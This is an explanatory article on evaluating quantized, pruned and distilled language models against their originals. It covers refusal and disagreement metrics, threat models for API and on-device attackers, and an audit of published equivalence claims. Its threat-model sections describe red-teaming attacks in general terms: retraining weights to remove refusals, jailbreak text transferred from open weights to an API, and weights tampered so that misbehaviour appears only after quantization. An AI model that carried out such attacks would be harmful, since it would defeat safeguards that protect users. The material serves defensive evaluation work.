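# Testing compressed machine-learning models for security, privacy and safety risks against their uncompressed originals

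## What compression changes and what a comparison with the original measures

Model compression reduces the storage or computation that a trained machine-learning model needs. A neural network consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the network does its task well. Large language models have billions of weights, so developers often compress a model before releasing it. They may store each weight with fewer bits (quantization), remove some of the weights (pruning), or train a smaller model to imitate the larger one (distillation). The compressed model can answer differently from the original, so the results of safety tests run on the original may not hold for the version people use.

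This is the normal route for models that people run on their own machines. According to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), most deployments built on llama.cpp, a program for running language models on a wide range of hardware, use quantized files rather than full-precision ones. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, says that developers often check that the compressed model still writes and answers well, but test its safety later or not at all.

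Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for both an original model and its compressed versions. Beam is a language model with 501 billion parameters, and Reflection releases it in three versions. The original uses a 16-bit number format and takes up 934 GiB, the 8-bit version takes up 469 GiB, and the 4-bit version takes up about 274 GiB. The headline safety figure, that Beam refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9% of the time, is for the 16-bit model, but Reflection serves the 4-bit version. On the same safety tests, the 8-bit model scored 89.7% and the 4-bit model 88.5%. The 4-bit model's drop of 0.4 percentage points may well be negligible, but an average can stay level while many individual answers change, and the same change can look large or small depending on how the evaluator expresses it.

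### Quantization

A common rounding rule, in the notation of Fu, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, turns a weight x into an integer q:

q = round(x/Δ) + z, where Δ = (max − min)/(2^b − 1)

Here b is the number of bits, and max and min are the largest and smallest values in the group of numbers being rounded. Δ is the step between neighbouring storable values, and z, the zero-point, is the integer that stands for zero. To use the weight again, the program computes (q − z) × Δ.

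If weights between −1 and 1 are stored in 4 bits, they can take 16 values with 15 steps between them, so Δ = 2/15, or about 0.133. A weight of 0.30 lies 2.25 steps above zero and rounds to 2 steps. With a zero-point of 8, the file holds the integer 10, and the network computes with about 0.27 instead of 0.30. The error is a quarter of a step, which is also the average that Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) give in *AWQ* for this kind of rounding. The same weight becomes 0.298 with 8 bits, where the step is about 0.008, and zero with 2 bits, where the step is 0.67. Fu and colleagues call 4 and 8 bits the most widely adopted settings.

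The step depends on the extreme values, so a few large weights can make the rounding of all the others less accurate. If the group ran from −4 to 4, the 4-bit step would be 0.53 and the weight of 0.30 would round to 0.53. Practical formats limit this error by giving each small block of weights its own scale. Beam's 4-bit format uses one scale for every 16 values, and the older llama.cpp formats use one for every 32, as *Llamas on the Web* (2026) explains.

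Two "4-bit" versions of the same model can differ in which layers are rounded and in whether activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for each input, are rounded as well as weights. Evaluators who each test "the 4-bit version" may therefore be testing quite different things. Beam's 4-bit version rounds both weights and activations, but only in its "expert" layers, sub-networks that the model switches on selectively. It keeps the attention layers at 16 bits. Many other 4-bit models round only the weights.

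Developers can quantize a model after training or during it. Quantization after training rounds the finished weights, sometimes using a small sample of data. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that this usually takes a few thousand data samples and a few hours of computation. Quantization during training accounts for the rounding as the model learns, so that the weights adapt to it. This is harder because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so training needs an approximation to determine which way to adjust the weight. It also takes far more computation, and *LLMCBench* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) notes that quantization after training is more popular for large language models for this reason.

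When a developer rounds a finished model, an original exists that differs from the compressed model only in the rounding, so an evaluator can attribute a change in behaviour to the rounding. A model quantized during training has usually had additional training, so a difference from the original may come from the quantization, the additional training, or both.

GPTQ, one of three names that recur in studies of compressed language models, is a method of quantizing a model after training. It works one layer at a time and looks for rounded weights Ŵ that keep the layer's output close to the original by minimizing ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W is the layer's original weights and X is its inputs on the sample data. After rounding each weight, it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the error. Frantar and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize models of about 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits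 per weight in roughly four hours on one graphics processor.

AWQ also quantizes a model after training and leaves the activations unrounded. Lin and colleagues found that 1% or less of the weights matter far more than the rest, and that these weights can be found by looking for the inputs with the largest activations. AWQ multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged but shrinks the rounding error on those weights. In a test at 3 bits on a model with 6.7 billion weights, plain rounding raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 10.86 to 23.54. Doubling the most important 1% of the weights before rounding reduced it to 11.92.

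GGUF is a file format that the llama.cpp project introduced in August 2023, according to PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' registry of file formats. Hugging Face's documentation page *GGUF* describes a single file that holds a model's weights and metadata and supports many quantized data types. A GGUF file may hold weights at around 2 bits, at 8 bits, or unquantized, so the reader can't infer the bit-width from the label alone. According to *Llamas on the Web*, llama.cpp's quantization tools have adopted techniques from both GPTQ and AWQ, so GGUF isn't strictly an alternative to those two methods. In a study that compares "GGUF" with GPTQ, "GGUF" normally means llama.cpp's own rounding schemes, and the reader needs the exact scheme (such as Q4_K_M) to know what the evaluator tested.

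### Pruning and distillation

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes them. Yang and colleagues distinguish between removing single weights wherever they seem unimportant, removing two out of every four weights in a fixed pattern, and removing whole channels. A more regular pattern makes it easier for hardware to take advantage of the removed weights, but gives the method less freedom to keep important ones.

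Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs or internal representations of a large "teacher". *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) describes a common combination in which developers prune a model, then repair the pruned version by using the original as its teacher. A distilled student has its own training history, and possibly its own training data, so lost precision alone doesn't explain how it differs from the original.

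The methods also change a model to very different degrees. Von Rad and colleagues tested one language model with 8 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. It scored 76.8% before compression, 73.3% after 4-bit AWQ, 51.6% in the better of two pruned and distilled versions, and 19.5% after a pruning method removed half of its weights. These results are for one model at default settings, but they show that a "compressed" model may perform almost as well as the original or lose most of its accuracy. A safety finding about one method is therefore weak evidence about another.

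### Why averages can hold while answers change

Each number inside a network is a sum of many products of weights and inputs. Rounding pushes some products up and others down, so much of the error cancels. The remaining error slightly changes the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. The top two answers may swap places if the original model gives them similar probabilities, such as 0.41 and 0.39, but not if the probabilities are as far apart as 0.90 and 0.05.

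*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap in probability between a model's top two options on multiple-choice questions, called the top margin, and found that it was larger on questions the model got right. For the chat version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, the average margin on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 0.758 for correct answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. Compression accordingly changed a larger share of the wrong answers. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of that model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its correct ones.

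Compression can change many individual answers while barely changing average accuracy, because the gains offset most of the losses. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If compression changes 5% of the correct answers, 30 become wrong. If it also changes 13% of the 400 wrong answers, or 52, and 40% of those become correct, the model gains about 21 correct answers. Accuracy falls from 60.0% to 59.1%, but 51 questions, or 5.1%, have switched between right and wrong. This percentage is the disagreement rate, which Dutta and colleagues call "flips". In their experiments, accuracy mostly stayed within 1 percentage point of the 16-bit baseline, while the disagreement rate reached 13.6%.

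Small disturbances have more chances to matter in open-ended text, because each word a model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Reflection AI fed the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Beam the same 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and checked whether both ranked the same next token highest. They agreed 96.8% of the time. If the disagreements fell independently and evenly, a 100-token passage would have about a 4% chance of containing none. They surely do not fall evenly, and many will be harmless changes in phrasing. But the mean change across 22 capability benchmarks was only −0.45 percentage points, and nobody could have inferred the rate of token disagreement from that average.

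Dutta and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report distance from the original alongside accuracy, and Reflection's experience supports this. When its engineers compared several recipes for the 4-bit version, noise moved scores on single benchmarks by up to 3.2 points, so they chose by the statistical distance between each version's predictions and the original's. Safety evaluators can't rely on distance alone, though, because it measures how much a model has changed, not whether it has become more harmful.

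The same reasoning should apply to refusals, although Dutta and colleagues tested question answering. Beam's scores of 88.9% and 88.5% would result if, out of 1,000 harmful requests, the 4-bit model newly answered 4 and changed nothing else, or if it newly answered 52 and newly refused 48. Only a request-by-request comparison, with statistics for paired results, can distinguish these cases. The difference could matter a good deal if the 52 were concentrated in one dangerous subject, or if an attacker could search for them, which a fixed set of test questions does not do. Changes are less able to cancel out when the original model already refuses nearly every harmful request. If it refuses 990 of 1,000, the compressed model can newly refuse at most ten, so any large number of changes must lower the refusal rate.

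### Difference and ratio

Evaluators commonly compare the two models' rates on a risk metric by taking their difference or their ratio. The baseline here is the original model, though some studies choose another. If p₀ is the baseline's rate and p₁ is the compressed model's rate, the difference is p₁ − p₀, in percentage points, and the ratio is p₁/p₀.

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests and the compressed model to 2%, and both refuse the rest. The harmful-answer rate has doubled, while the refusal rate has fallen to about 0.99 of its original value. Both rates have changed by one percentage point. The size of the difference is the same whichever outcome the evaluator counts, but the ratio depends heavily on that choice.

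Published figures show the same pattern. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) includes results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after GPTQ on the English part of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts. The table lists these results alongside the invented case and Beam. For Beam, the rate of harmful requests not refused is 100% minus the published refusal rate.

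| Model and outcome counted | Original | Compressed | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case, harmful answers | 1% | 2% | +1.0 | 2.00 |
| Invented case, refusals | 99% | 98% | −1.0 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unsafe answers | 15.98% | 19.15% | +3.2 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, safe answers | 83.28% | 78.73% | −4.6 | 0.95 |
| Beam (4-bit), harmful requests not refused | 11.1% | 11.5% | +0.4 | 1.04 |
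| Beam (4-bit), refusals | 88.9% | 88.5% | −0.4 | 1.00 |

The two Llama differences are not the same size because the study also counted invalid responses, which rose from 0.3% to 1.6%. When there are more than two possible outcomes, even the difference can depend on which outcome is chosen. The study reports standard deviations above 3 points for the unsafe rates, about as large as the rise itself, and neither "up 3.2 points" nor "up by a fifth" reflects that spread.

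Existing studies use both conventions. Kadadekar reports changes in percentage points from the 16-bit model. Von Rad and colleagues divide the compressed model's score by the original's and multiply by 100, so 100 means no loss. Where lower scores are better, they first subtract each score from 100. In the invented case, where harmful answers double from 1% to 2%, this gives 98/99, or a score of about 99. A doubling from 20% to 40% would score 75. The formula is consistent, but at low rates of harm it obscures the change a safety evaluator is looking for.

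A ratio of harm rates can make a small change look large. In a test of 100 requests, a doubling from 1% to 2% rests on a single extra harmful answer, and the ratio is undefined if the original model gave none. The difference is more useful for estimating consequences, because an increase of one percentage point means 10,000 more harmful answers per million harmful requests, whether the rate rose from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 51%. The ratio is better for showing that a safeguard that rarely failed now fails twice as often. If an evaluator publishes both models' harm rates and the number of requests tested, readers can calculate the difference and the ratio themselves. They can't recover the rates from either measure alone.

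## Deciding which attackers and attacks to test

How often a model gives harmful answers depends partly on who is attacking it. A model might give harmful answers to 1% of requests when people ask plainly, and to many more when someone spends a week looking for wording that works. To compare a compressed model with its original, an evaluator therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. European rules for general-purpose AI call a related exercise "risk modelling". In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) complain that much of the work on attacks against pruned networks lacks a clear threat model or uses unsuitable attacks.

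A hypothetical company sells an assistant that answers questions about text and photographs. The company took a base model from another developer, trained it further on its own customer-support records, and runs the result at 16 bits on its servers. Customers use it through an API, which lets them send requests and receive answers without having a copy of the model. The company also wants a phone app that works offline, so it pays a contractor to convert the same model to 4 bits, and the app installs that file on every customer's phone. Is the phone version riskier than the API version, and if so, did rounding the model from 16 bits to 4 cause the difference?

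### The parts of a threat model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts them by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Vassilev and colleagues list three attacker goals for systems that classify or predict: making the system unavailable, making it produce wrong outputs (an integrity violation), and extracting private information. For systems that generate text or images, they add misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs. All four apply to the assistant. A fraudster who doctors a photograph so that another customer's assistant misreads it violates integrity, while a customer who coaxes the assistant into giving dangerous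 instructions is attempting misuse. A competitor who copies the model is committing a privacy attack in NIST's terms, because "privacy" there covers the secrecy of the model as well as of its training data.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box, meaning little or no knowledge of the system, to white-box, meaning full knowledge, including the training data. Vassilev and colleagues call anything in between gray-box. By their definition, a customer who extracts the 4-bit file from the phone app is a gray-box attacker, because the file contains the weights but not the support records. Other researchers use "white-box" for anyone who has the weights. Because the labels are ambiguous, an evaluator should list what the attacker had.

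Access (NIST's "capabilities") is what the attacker can do or change. It includes sending queries, altering the model's inputs, planting documents for it to read, and controlling the training data, source code or model weights. An API that returns the probability of each possible answer reveals more than one that returns only the answer. Someone with the model file from a phone can read every number the network computes and change any of them.

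Evaluators should state the attacker's budget separately, because most attacks succeed more often with more attempts. A budget may be a number of queries, an amount of computing time, or, for altered images, the largest change the attacker may make. Vassilev and colleagues don't give budget its own heading, but they warn that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find.

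Merkle and colleagues give a useful example of a complete attacker description. Their attacker wants any wrong classification, knows everything about the network, and builds each attack on the exact pruned model under test (an adaptive attack). They chose four budgets for each kind of attack, so that the weakest had no effect on the unpruned model and the strongest fooled it on more than half of the test images. Setting the range on the unpruned model is good practice because the test could not show an improvement from compression if the attack always failed against the original, or any added harm if it always succeeded.

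### What practitioners report

Surveys of machine-learning practitioners offer some evidence about which attackers are realistic. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that two kinds of attack occur in practice: evasion, where someone alters an input to cause a mistake, and poisoning, where someone tampers with training data. Respondents were more worried about ordinary security problems, such as poor access control and theft of computing resources. When they dismissed an attack as irrelevant, it was often because their application or deployment made it infeasible. Moving a model from a server to a phone may remove that protection.

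However, how much practitioners worry about an attack is a poor guide to how exposed they are to it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. It also cites an interview study in which 24% of practitioners had heard of none of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with a background in machine learning. This is weak evidence, because they had only 12 respondents, some recruited at a 2023 conference. But it is consistent with the larger 2022 survey, in which people who knew more about such attacks rated them as more concerning.

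Questions about access are more useful, since practitioners should know what they let outsiders do. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners such questions between April and July 2023. In 32.8% of cases, outsiders could send queries and see the outputs but had no access to the weights or training data. In 25.1%, outsiders had no access, and another 25.1% of respondents left at least one relevant question blank. Only 7.7% said that their model's weights were publicly available. The conditions for evasion existed in 4.1% of cases for an attacker with the weights and in 34.6% for an attacker without them.

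Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that published attacks need. About 16% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, and about 16% set no limit, but only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Eight of the 11 black-box evasion attacks in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000. Evaluators of the hypothetical API would benefit from testing one budget below 100 queries and one without a limit, as well as the middle range that researchers favour. Grosse and colleagues add that a company can easily change a query limit, so a security assessment shouldn't depend on one.

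These figures are limited because the respondents described their own systems, most of their employers had headquarters in Europe or North America, and the survey is more than three years old. The survey also counted a company's clients as insiders, along with its employees, so its figures for outsiders may leave out paying customers. Most importantly, the 4.1% is a share of companies and is of little use for judging any one of them. A company that ships its weights inside an app is in that small group, and its evaluators have to test for an attacker who has the weights, however rare such attackers are elsewhere.

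### From attackers to attack families

Four attackers follow from the way the hypothetical company deploys its model:

- An API customer can send requests and read answers. The company can filter both, count the requests and close the account.
- A phone owner can copy the 4-bit file, run it in other software without any filter, make as many attempts as their hardware allows, and retrain the model to stop refusing.
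- A sender of content never uses the victim's assistant directly, but sends a photograph or document that the victim's assistant will read. Every phone holds the same file, so the sender can buy the app and practise on their own copy first.
- A weight supplier, here the contractor or the developer of the base model, can change the weights before the company receives them.

Each attacker can try one or more families of attack. For each family, the table gives the attacker's access in the two deployments, a risk metric, and the baseline run an evaluator needs to attribute a difference to compression.

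| Attack family | Access through the API | Access on the phone | Risk metric | Required baseline run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Queries and answers | Weights and all internal values | Share of correctly handled inputs that become wrong, within a stated limit on the change | Original model, attacked afresh with the same access and limit |
| Membership inference (was this record in the training data?) | Queries and answers, perhaps probabilities | Weights and exact probabilities | Share of training records identified, at a fixed rate of false alarms | Original model, with the same records and the same access |
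| Model extraction | Queries and answers | The file itself | Agreement between the copy and its target, for a stated number of queries | Original model behind the same API, with the same number of queries |
| Harmful requests | Queries, subject to the company's filters | Queries without filters, and the power to retrain | Share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer | Original model, with the same requests, instructions, filters and number of attempts |
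| Tampered weights | Supplier's control of the base model | Supplier's control of the base model or the 4-bit file | Share of test items on which the supplied model departs from a trusted one | Trusted copy of the model, quantized in the same way |

The denominator of each metric in the table needs to be chosen as carefully as the attack. If the 4-bit model misclassifies more photographs than the 16-bit model before any attack, counting those errors as successful attacks would exaggerate the attack's effect. Counting only the photographs that each model classifies correctly before the attack avoids this, but the two models are then tested on different sets of photographs. Reporting both models' accuracy before and after the attack lets the reader see both the initial difference between the models and the effect of the attack.

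### Model extraction

In an extraction attack through an API, the attacker sends the model many inputs and trains a copy on those inputs and the model's outputs. Evaluators usually measure how closely the copy matches its target and how many queries the attacker needed, which varies enormously. *DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025) describes one well-known attack on image classifiers that uses publicly available pictures, and others that generate their own pictures but need millions of queries. All the attacks it considers need the API to return probabilities, but researchers have also built some that need only the top answer.

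Stealing a model often leads to further attacks. Vassilev and colleagues point out that someone with a good copy can use stronger attacks that need the weights, then try the results on the real system. Khaled and colleagues give evasion and membership inference as examples. A low score for extraction therefore suggests that other risks are limited too, as long as the attacker has no easier way to get the weights.

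An attacker who has installed the phone app already has the model on their device and doesn't need to reconstruct it from its answers. An evaluator who tests the 4-bit version only through an API therefore can't conclude that it "resists extraction" on the phone. The phone file also exposes much of the API model. If the company's two versions agreed on the next token as often as the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Beam do, everyone with the app would have a close copy of the model the company meant to keep secret behind the API.

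Extraction still matters for compressed models that stay on a server, and Khaled and colleagues say that researchers have studied it little for quantized models. They propose a defence that trains the model during quantization to stay accurate while pushing its output probabilities away from the original's, so that the input-output pairs an attacker collects make worse training data. Because this difference is deliberate, an evaluator who counts distance from the original as damage would mark the model down for its defence.

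### The same attacker or the realistic attacker

An evaluator can test the compressed model and the original against the same attacker, or test each against the attacker it will actually face. These two tests measure different things, and readers often confuse their results.

Suppose evaluators send harmful requests to both versions of the assistant, first with a customer's API access and then with access to the weights. The attack success rates below are invented.

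| Attacker | 16-bit original | 4-bit model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| API customer | 4% | 5% | +1 |
| Holder of the weights | 30% | 33% | +3 |

Each row holds the attacker constant, so the difference across it shows the effect of compression alone, which is 1 point for the weaker attacker and 3 points for the stronger. The change in deployed risk is the difference along the diagonal, because the launch changes both the model and the attacker's access to it. Today customers use the 16-bit model through the API, where attacks succeed 4% of the time. After the launch, phone owners will hold the 4-bit weights, where attacks succeed 33% of the time, a rise of 29 points.

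Writing r(m, a) for the success rate of attacker a against model m, the rise splits into two parts:

r(4-bit, weights) − r(16-bit, API) = [r(4-bit, API) − r(16-bit, API)] + [r(4-bit, weights) − r(4-bit, API)]

Changing the precision first and the access second attributes 1 of the 29 points to compression and 28 to weight access. Reversing the order attributes 3 points to compression and 26 to access. The split depends on the order because compression does more damage here when the attacker is stronger, and an evaluator needs all four runs to find that out. Evaluators are most likely to omit the run in which the attacker has the original model's weights, because in this deployment nobody outside the company will ever have them.

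Confusing the two comparisons leads to bad decisions. If the company attributed the 29 points to quantization, it might spend months on a more precise rounding method, which could recover at most 3 points. If it took the 1 point as the phone app's added risk, it would launch the app based on a test that left out the main change. An engineer choosing between two 4-bit methods needs the same-attacker comparison, while whoever decides whether to ship the app needs the realistic one. If a model's 16-bit weights are already public, attackers can get either version, so the two comparisons are largely the same.

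Vassilev and colleagues say that quantized models inherit the weaknesses of their originals and add some of their own. Only a baseline run on the original with the same attacker can separate inherited weaknesses from added ones. Without the 16-bit original's rate of 30%, someone might publish the quantized model's 33% as a finding about quantization, even though the original has nearly the same weakness.

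Testing against the strongest attackers can also hide the effect of compression completely. Anyone who controls the weights can retrain a model to remove its refusals, an attack that Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention. If retraining raised the attack's success rate to 95% on both versions, the difference due to compression would be zero, while the deployed risk would have risen by 91 points. That zero would mean that the refusals no longer protected either version against this attacker, not that compression had left them intact.

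Testing both models against the same attacker also means giving the attacker the same budget, measured either in attempts or in money. A 4-bit model is usually cheaper to run, so the same amount of money may buy more attempts against it than against the original. Equal attempts better isolate the effect of compression, while equal spending is closer to what an attacker would experience. Either is defensible if the evaluator says which one was used.

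The company should also develop attacks on the 4-bit file and try them on the 16-bit model, a run that the two-by-two table leaves out. The hypothetical phone app would let attackers practise on a model closely related to the one behind the API, and Vassilev and colleagues report that some attack texts developed on models with public weights also work on closed models available only through an API. If these attacks succeeded 10% of the time instead of 4%, launching the app would have raised the attack success rate against the API by 6 percentage points, even though the API had not changed.

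### Testing the file and software that will ship

An evaluator can learn little about the phone app from any of these runs without testing the file that the app installs. Because 4-bit versions of one model can differ so much, a vendor's results for "the 4-bit model" may not apply to the version customers have. If the evaluator records a cryptographic hash of the tested file, a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does, the company can check that it ships the same file.

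The serving software matters too, because it shapes much of what users see as the model's behaviour. It formats the request, adds the company's standing instructions, sets how randomly the model chooses its words, and may filter inputs and outputs. It also does the low-precision arithmetic, so a laboratory program that only simulates 4-bit rounding on a server may not produce quite the same numbers as the phone. Grosse and colleagues criticize research for studying models on their own when companies embed them in larger systems.

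To isolate the effect of compression, the evaluator should run both models in the same software with the same instructions and filters. A common mistake would be to test the API with its filters on and the 4-bit file without any, then attribute the difference to quantization. To measure deployed risk, the evaluator should test each product as shipped, then test the phone file again outside the app. Testing the shipped app covers an ordinary user who asks a harmful question or a stranger who supplies a doctored photograph. The test outside the app covers a phone owner who has copied the file, because that attacker chooses the software and will leave the filters out.

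Vassilev and colleagues advise organizations that deploy quantized models to monitor the models' behaviour continuously. The company can do this for its API, but it may never see the requests people make to an offline app, and it can't withdraw a file that someone has copied. Tests before launch therefore have to catch more of the problems in the phone model than in the server model, which the company can still correct later.

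### Weights from an untrusted supplier

The hypothetical company depends on two outsiders for its weights, which is common. Of the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed, 48.1% took models from third parties and trained them further, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a language model can look sound at full precision and misbehave once someone quantizes it. A clean result for the 16-bit model therefore doesn't show that the 4-bit file is safe, even when the company gets the model from the base model's developer and does the rounding itself.

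One way to check a supplied model is to compare its outputs, token by token, with those of a trusted reference. Quantization alone also changes outputs, so the check has to distinguish rounding from tampering. In 2026, *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reported a test of one such technique, Token-DiFR, which its developers had designed to allow for ordinary quantization noise. With a full-precision reference, the technique flagged tampered models but also flagged untampered 4-bit deployments, across three base models and two 4-bit formats.

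The baseline had caused the false alarms. They disappeared when the researchers compared each 4-bit model with a trusted reference at the same precision, and the test still caught every tampered model they tried. The trial covered only a few small models, so the absence of false alarms doesn't establish a reliable error rate for larger systems. The hypothetical company could make the same kind of comparison because it has its own 16-bit weights and can convert them with the contractor's settings. A company that had only downloaded a finished 4-bit file couldn't create this reference, because it would have no trusted original to convert.

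## An audit of claims that compressed models match their originals

An evaluator can put the same questions to a compressed model and its original, then sort the questions into four groups. In this invented example, each model answers 1,000 questions.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 40 | 260 | 300 |
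| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The original model's accuracy on 1,000 test inputs is 70%, and the compressed model's is 69%. The compressed model gets 50 inputs wrong that the original got right, and 40 right that the original got wrong. Accuracy therefore drops by only one percentage point, but the disagreement rate, which counts both kinds of change, is 9%. Accuracies of 70% and 69% alone are compatible with any disagreement rate from 1% to 61%.

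Dutta and colleagues brought this "flips" measure to the evaluation of compressed language models, but related measures are older. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), Hooker and colleagues asked in 2019 which examples a compressed model forgets, and Xu and colleagues measured in 2021 how often compressing the language model BERT changed its predicted labels.

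Dutta and colleagues leave questions that both models get wrong in different ways out of their disagreement rates, partly because two models rarely word a free-form answer identically. On multiple-choice tests, counting these changes would have raised the rates by a further 20% to 40%. A safety evaluator should be cautious about leaving them out. If the original gives a vague answer to a dangerous request and the compressed model gives a precise one, both answers may count as failures, in which case the disagreement rate won't include the change.

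Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy alone may be enough to judge a compressed model when the benchmark closely resembles the task people will use the model for. But developers offer compressed models as substitutes for the originals, and people use language models for much more than multiple-choice questions. In 80 two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4, the compressed models with high disagreement rates did worse than their originals. Because the test was small and the judge was automated, this is only modest evidence that disagreement reveals damage that accuracy misses.

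### Disagreement in published results

In the August preprint *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) measured how common this cancellation is. Singh collected question-by-question results that others had published for models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. This gave 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one benchmark or part of one. Singh kept a question only if both models had received identical prompts.

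The median disagreement rate was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 percentage points. In 145 comparisons the compressed model had the same accuracy as its original, but in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. The most extreme case was a GPTQ version of Baize, a model with 7 billion weights, on 198 geography questions. Compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, so both versions scored 42.9% even though the results changed on a third of the questions.

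The multiple of five is specific to this set of results. If gains and losses balance in the long run, any net change on a particular test is due to chance and shrinks as the test gets longer, while the disagreement rate does not. At 12% disagreement, chance alone would typically produce a net change of about 1.7 points on 198 questions, but only 0.2 points on the 14,042 questions of the full MMLU test. The ratio of disagreement to net change would be about 7 on the small test and about 60 on the large one. Many of Singh's comparisons cover a single MMLU subject, so the figure of five partly reflects how short those tests are.

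The results came from a public leaderboard, where volunteers had submitted quantized versions of 2023-era models, and from the companies Neural Magic and Red Hat, which had published results for their own versions of Llama 3.1.

| | Leaderboard models | Llama 3.1 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median disagreement rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change in accuracy | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
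| Statistically detectable difference | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The last three rows are shares of comparisons, and they add up to slightly more than 100% because a few comparisons met both conditions. The newer models disagree with their originals about a third as often as the older ones do, although neither group is a random sample of compressed models. In both groups, most tests were too short to show either that compression had changed accuracy or that it had kept accuracy within 2 points of the original's.

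### Two 4-bit versions of the same model

Many developers have decided to compress and only need to choose a method. Singh compared two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, at 4 bits on four small language models and two benchmarks, MMLU and the GSM8K mathematics problems. Both methods use a sample of text to guide the rounding. Singh drew five samples from the same collection of web text and gave both methods the same sample each time, so different data could not explain any difference between them.

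On GSM8K, the GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.28% and the AWQ versions 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. On 9.12% of the problems only GPTQ was right, and on 8.54% only AWQ was right. The gap is the difference between these two percentages, and the disagreement rate is their sum, 17.66%. Because both versions are compressed, these figures don't directly measure how far either one differs from the original.

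GPTQ's lead also depended on the text sample. Across the five samples it was +2.2, +1.6, −2.3, +0.2 and +1.2 points. In 5 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark, the method that scored higher with one sample scored lower with another. The reversals on GSM8K are hard to interpret because Singh used only 1,000 problems, so gaps of a point or two could reflect which problems were in the test. Two of the reversals were on MMLU, where this explanation is much less plausible because the test had more than 14,000 questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, GPTQ trailed AWQ by 4.7 points with one sample and led by 1.8 with another.

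Averaging over the five samples gave a steadier ranking in most combinations, but a developer usually quantizes a model once and releases that file. Two files labeled with the same model, method and bit-width can therefore differ by several points.

### What 16 published claims report

Singh also audited claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, or nearly as well. The claims came from papers that introduced compression methods, official pages for quantized models, and documentation for software that runs them. Singh found 17 candidate claims and dropped one because the sentence recorded for it did not appear in the source.

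None of the 16 remaining sources declared a margin, the largest difference from the baseline that its developers would accept. (The top margin in Dutta and colleagues' work is a different measure, the gap between two answer probabilities.) Ten made their claim only in words such as "negligible". Six gave numbers, but these were all measured afterwards, such as the percentage of the original's score that the compressed model kept. No source released question-by-question results for the tasks behind its claim, although three did so for other tasks.

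By Singh's formula, ten of the 11 claims that could be assessed were tested on enough questions for a 2-point margin. The exception was the GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 questions when the formula required 2,010. No source had reported a disagreement rate, so Singh estimated one from the 1,707 comparisons. With a slightly lower estimate, the GPTQ paper would have had enough questions too. Singh could not assess the other five claims, usually because the source omitted the number of questions or the original model's score.

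Singh objects that readers can't check these claims, but the audit gives no reason to think any of them is false. Its main finding is easy to verify, since anyone can search 16 documents for a margin. The judgements about test size are less secure. Singh discloses working alone, using language models to extract the details and then resolving the models' disagreements, and changing the number of claims counted as too weakly tested from one to four and back to one.

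The preprint proposes a reporting standard with five lines:

1. Declare a margin before running the test.
2. Run a paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the disagreement rate beside the net change in accuracy.
4. State how many items the test used and how many the margin requires.
5. Release the result for every item.

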